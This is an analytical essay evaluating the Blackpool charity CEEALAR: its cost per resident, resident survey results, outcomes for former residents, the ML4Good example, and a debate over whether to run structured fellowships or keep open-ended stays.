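In November 2023, CEEALAR put its cost at $750 per person per month. Earlier that year, commenters on its Manifund page had been discussing a figure of $1,400, which was probably a better estimate because the charity's actual spending works out to roughly that much per person with 15 residents.

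The 2024 figure is better supported. CEEALAR spent about £13,800 a month that year and filled 56% of its space, which would be 15 to 17 people. That is about $1,040 to $1,180 per person a month, only a little above the "just under $1000" it quoted for a target of 20 residents.

Even the £1,360 in the table is only about $1,700, less than a third of the $5,500 that CEEALAR gave as the cost of an independent researcher. The 2026 budget with 16 residents comes to about $1,850 each, or a third of the cost of an independent researcher. At that cost, about one resident in 12 would have to succeed in the earlier example, rather than one in 22. By the 2025 appeal, CEEALAR had stopped quoting a cost per resident and said only that it was about half as expensive as London or San Francisco.

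### Is the comparison fair?

CEEALAR based the $5,500 on payouts from EA Funds, the group of grant-making funds that includes EAIF. Its other comparisons gave quite different ratios. In 2023 its operations manager said that independent researchers cost about three times as much as residents. In November of that year CEEALAR said a funder could support someone for six months with $4,500 rather than $45,000, a ratio of ten. The 2024 figures give a ratio of five and a half. Researchers' pay can't have changed that much in about a year, so donors shouldn't put much weight on any one of these ratios.

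A research grant also usually has to replace a salary, so it covers travel, debts, tax and perhaps a family as well as rent and food. CEEALAR provides a room, food and a desk, and its stipends in 2022/23 came to about £12 a month for each of 20 residents. Most residents therefore have to pay their other bills from savings or other income, so the donor saves money partly because residents bear some of the costs. This also limits whom CEEALAR can help, because someone with children or a mortgage probably can't accept the offer.

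CEEALAR residents also differ from people on research grants. A grantee has usually persuaded a funder that they can already do the work, while many residents are still learning, so a month of a resident's time isn't equivalent to a month of a grantee's.

Free property and labour make CEEALAR look slightly cheaper than it is. Its accounts include no rent, and Colbourn worked part-time as executive director without pay, according to CEEALAR's announcement of his successor. But property in Blackpool costs so little that this hardly affects the comparison. For each of 20 residents, a 5% annual return on the original building's £135,000 valuation would add £28 a month, and paying a director the manager's salary would add another £130.

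All these costs are averages. An extra resident costs much less, because wages and heating barely change when one more person moves in. If the "direct expenses" in the 2022/23 accounts are mostly food and similar costs, an extra resident cost between £170 and £280 a month. Filling an empty room is therefore cheap if someone else is already paying to keep the building open. But donors to the emergency appeals were paying to keep it open, so the average cost is the right one for them.

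### The survey results

CEEALAR reported in November 2025 that it had hosted 66 grantees so far that year, 36% more than the year before. It also reported that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been without CEEALAR, and that 89% said it was more impactful than EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

The appeal does not include the survey questions or the number of respondents. The productivity and conference figures almost certainly come from the questionnaire that CEEALAR requires guests to fill in before leaving. Making it compulsory helps, because unhappy guests can't easily skip it. But CEEALAR tells residents on the opening page of its *End of Stay Report* that a careful response is "one of the most important things you can do to help CEEALAR thrive", and that it needs their answers as evidence to secure further support. Guests who like the place and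 have just had weeks of cheap or free living will probably answer generously.

The 106% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were spread. Suppose nine residents say they got 50% more done than they would have elsewhere. A tenth does 42 hours of research a week at CEEALAR, but would otherwise have had a full-time job and done only six, so their increase is 600%. The average increase is 105%, although nine of the ten residents reported only 50%. The tenth resident's gain is real, but any grant that let them leave their job could have produced it.

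The testimonials vary in the same way. In CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, Alexandra estimated that she gained at least eight productive hours a week, or 20% of a 40-hour week. Another guest, Ouro, doubted that half as much work would have been possible anywhere else, which implies that the stay at least doubled Ouro's output.

The comparison with EA Global is an easy one for CEEALAR to win. A conference lasts a weekend and a stay lasts weeks or months, so most people would probably get more from the stay. Donors need to know which does more good for the same money, and the 89% figure doesn't measure that.

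Having 36% more grantees also doesn't necessarily mean 36% more work. With 20 residents at a time, 66 people in under 11 months implies an average stay of about three months, while in 2023 CEEALAR gave its average as four to six months. Shorter stays may well be an improvement, since they let CEEALAR try more people, but they also raise the number of grantees without filling more rooms.

### What happened to the residents afterwards?

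In 2023 Renan Araujo, a commenter on the Manifund page, asked CEEALAR for examples of successful projects that would not have happened without it. He also asked what share of stays led to projects worth more than their cost, and whether any had done harm.

The operations manager replied that CEEALAR knew something about roughly 200 past guests, at least half of whom were still working on effective altruism causes. The manager estimated that at least a third of that half could not have started or continued such work without CEEALAR, and that roughly ten guests, including an engineer at Google DeepMind, were in high-impact roles. The manager thought it unlikely that anyone was worse off for having come, and said that CEEALAR's serious failures had mostly affected its staff, through burnout. The manager apologised twice for the lack of data and promised to fix this before CEEALAR next applied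 for funding.

By the manager's estimates, about 33 people's careers depended on CEEALAR. It had by then spent roughly £650,000 since opening, or about £20,000 for each of them. That would support an independent researcher for less than five months at $5,500 a month. If the estimate is right, CEEALAR is an excellent use of money. But the case depends heavily on the manager's guess that a third of the people still in the field had no alternative. If only a tenth had none, the cost per person rises to £65,000.

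The fact that half of the guests stayed in the field is weak evidence that CEEALAR helped them, because people who move to Blackpool to work on these problems are already unusually committed, and many would have carried on anyway. Admission to selective outside programmes is better evidence, because the people choosing had no reason to make CEEALAR look good. CEEALAR reported in its 2021/22 accounts that former residents had won places on SERI MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, and it reported more places the following year. However, the accounts don't include how many residents applied or got in, and some might have succeeded without the stay.

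In both years the trustees also set a target for 50% of grantees to develop careers focused on the public benefit. They wrote about maintaining the percentage but did not say what the actual percentage was.

In July 2024, CEEALAR (2024) committed to publishing an annual impact report. In November 2025, it was still planning to build the system it needed to measure its results properly, with follow-ups 6, 12 and 24 months after each stay and a cost for each outcome. The staff departures of 2026 probably made this harder.

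### ML4Good

Yarrow Bouchard asked under the 2025 appeal whether CEEALAR had been instrumental in starting a charity or achieving anything else important. A team member replied 17 days later with a link to CEEALAR's impact page and one main example, the AI safety course provider ML4Good. The organisers of ML4Good's British branch met at CEEALAR, which also supported the project. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as a standalone organisation, which now has an 18-month grant to run 18 courses.

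It is a good example because the steps are easy to follow. Before their stay, the two residents had only volunteered in effective altruism. They won their funding and, according to CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023*, ran two British camps. But CEEALAR's description from autumn 2023 shows that ML4Good was already running courses in France, Germany and Switzerland. CEEALAR probably deserves a good deal of credit for the British branch and some for the later organisation, but not for the original idea.

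The case also depends on which costs donors count. Housing two people for six months at £820 a month each would have cost about £10,000, which is very little for a new branch of a training programme. But CEEALAR couldn't have known in advance which two residents to house, so on a hits-based argument the successes have to justify the cost of the whole building, which was £196,162 that year. ML4Good would need to be very valuable to do that alone, and its value depends on what its students go on to do.

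Other stories suggest how living together might help. Morgan, a former resident, heard about a large grant only because other people at the hotel were applying for it, and won it. Onicah was rejected by a programme that helps people start charities, but applied again after a six-month stay and passed every selection stage. However, former residents choose whether to be listed on the alumni page, so the page doesn't show how common such stories are.

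### How fundraising changed the programme

CEEALAR has adapted to what funders want, and has been fairly open about it. Its 2023 decision to concentrate on global catastrophic risks reflected its potential funding sources as well as its applicants. Before EAIF gave it a grant, CEEALAR publicly asked the fund whether it saw a role for this sort of shared housing and workspace, and "If so, what would you like it to look like?"

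The "AI Winter" season of 2024 came soon after the emergency grant from AISTOF, an AI safety fund. CEEALAR planned to bring together people working on technical research, policy and outreach for workshops and short projects until the end of January 2025. Guests paid what they could. CEEALAR's only two staff and some volunteers had to run the season on top of their normal work. AI safety had been a large part of the residents' work since the hotel opened, so the season changed the hotel's focus less than its timing might suggest.

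The fellowship planned for 2026, with mentors and expert talks, would have changed more. CEEALAR also wanted to run two hackathons of one to two weeks each. In its 2025 appeal, it asked readers whether it should focus on structured programmes like these or on open-ended stays.

### The dispute over structure

SecularSquirrel, a commenter, thought structured programmes would undermine what made CEEALAR valuable, because there were already plenty of AI safety fellowships but few places where people could work "without constantly performing for funders". The commenter thought CEEALAR should host as many people as cheaply as possible, accept that some would slack off, and rely on the law of large numbers. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee who posts as Arepo, also thought CEEALAR would lose much of its counterfactual value if it dropped open-ended stays, but accepted that it might have to do so to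 get the funding it needed to stay open.

Others saw more merit in structure. Chris Leong, a former resident, thought CEEALAR would learn more by trying it, but didn't want a "knock-off MATS". Peter Barnett replied that MATS had become so hard to get into that he would welcome knock-offs, because they would give people who narrowly missed out a chance to prove themselves. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, offered resources and accreditation for a Blackpool version. Gergo, a friend of CEEALAR's director, argued that younger people changing careers would benefit most from structure, and that funders would have a clearer idea of what they were paying for.

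SecularSquirrel's argument about large numbers is weaker than it sounds. Hosting more people makes the average result more predictable, but it produces more successes only if the extra people are about as promising as the others. CEEALAR also had empty rooms in 2023/24, so it was short of money and suitable applicants rather than space. With room for about 30, it could probably host a dozen fellows alongside 15 to 20 ordinary residents. The two groups would compete mainly for the time of a very small staff.

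The supporters of structure were right that funders find a fellowship easier to assess. But CEEALAR could measure the value of open-ended stays too. Whenever it has more good applicants than rooms, it could follow up with the people it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly turned away. If the two groups were doing equally well two years later, the stays probably made little difference. This would be a much better test than asking residents to imagine what they would have done without a stay, though CEEALAR would need several years to build a useful sample.

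There is no public sign that the fellowship ran. In spring 2026 CEEALAR's application page offered only grantee and patron stays, although CEEALAR was delaying some decisions so that it could group residents into cohorts. That May, an effective altruism opportunities board listed *Grantee Residency* under "Fellowship", but the listing describes the ordinary residency. The director who had planned the fellowship left in June, so it probably didn't run later in the year either.
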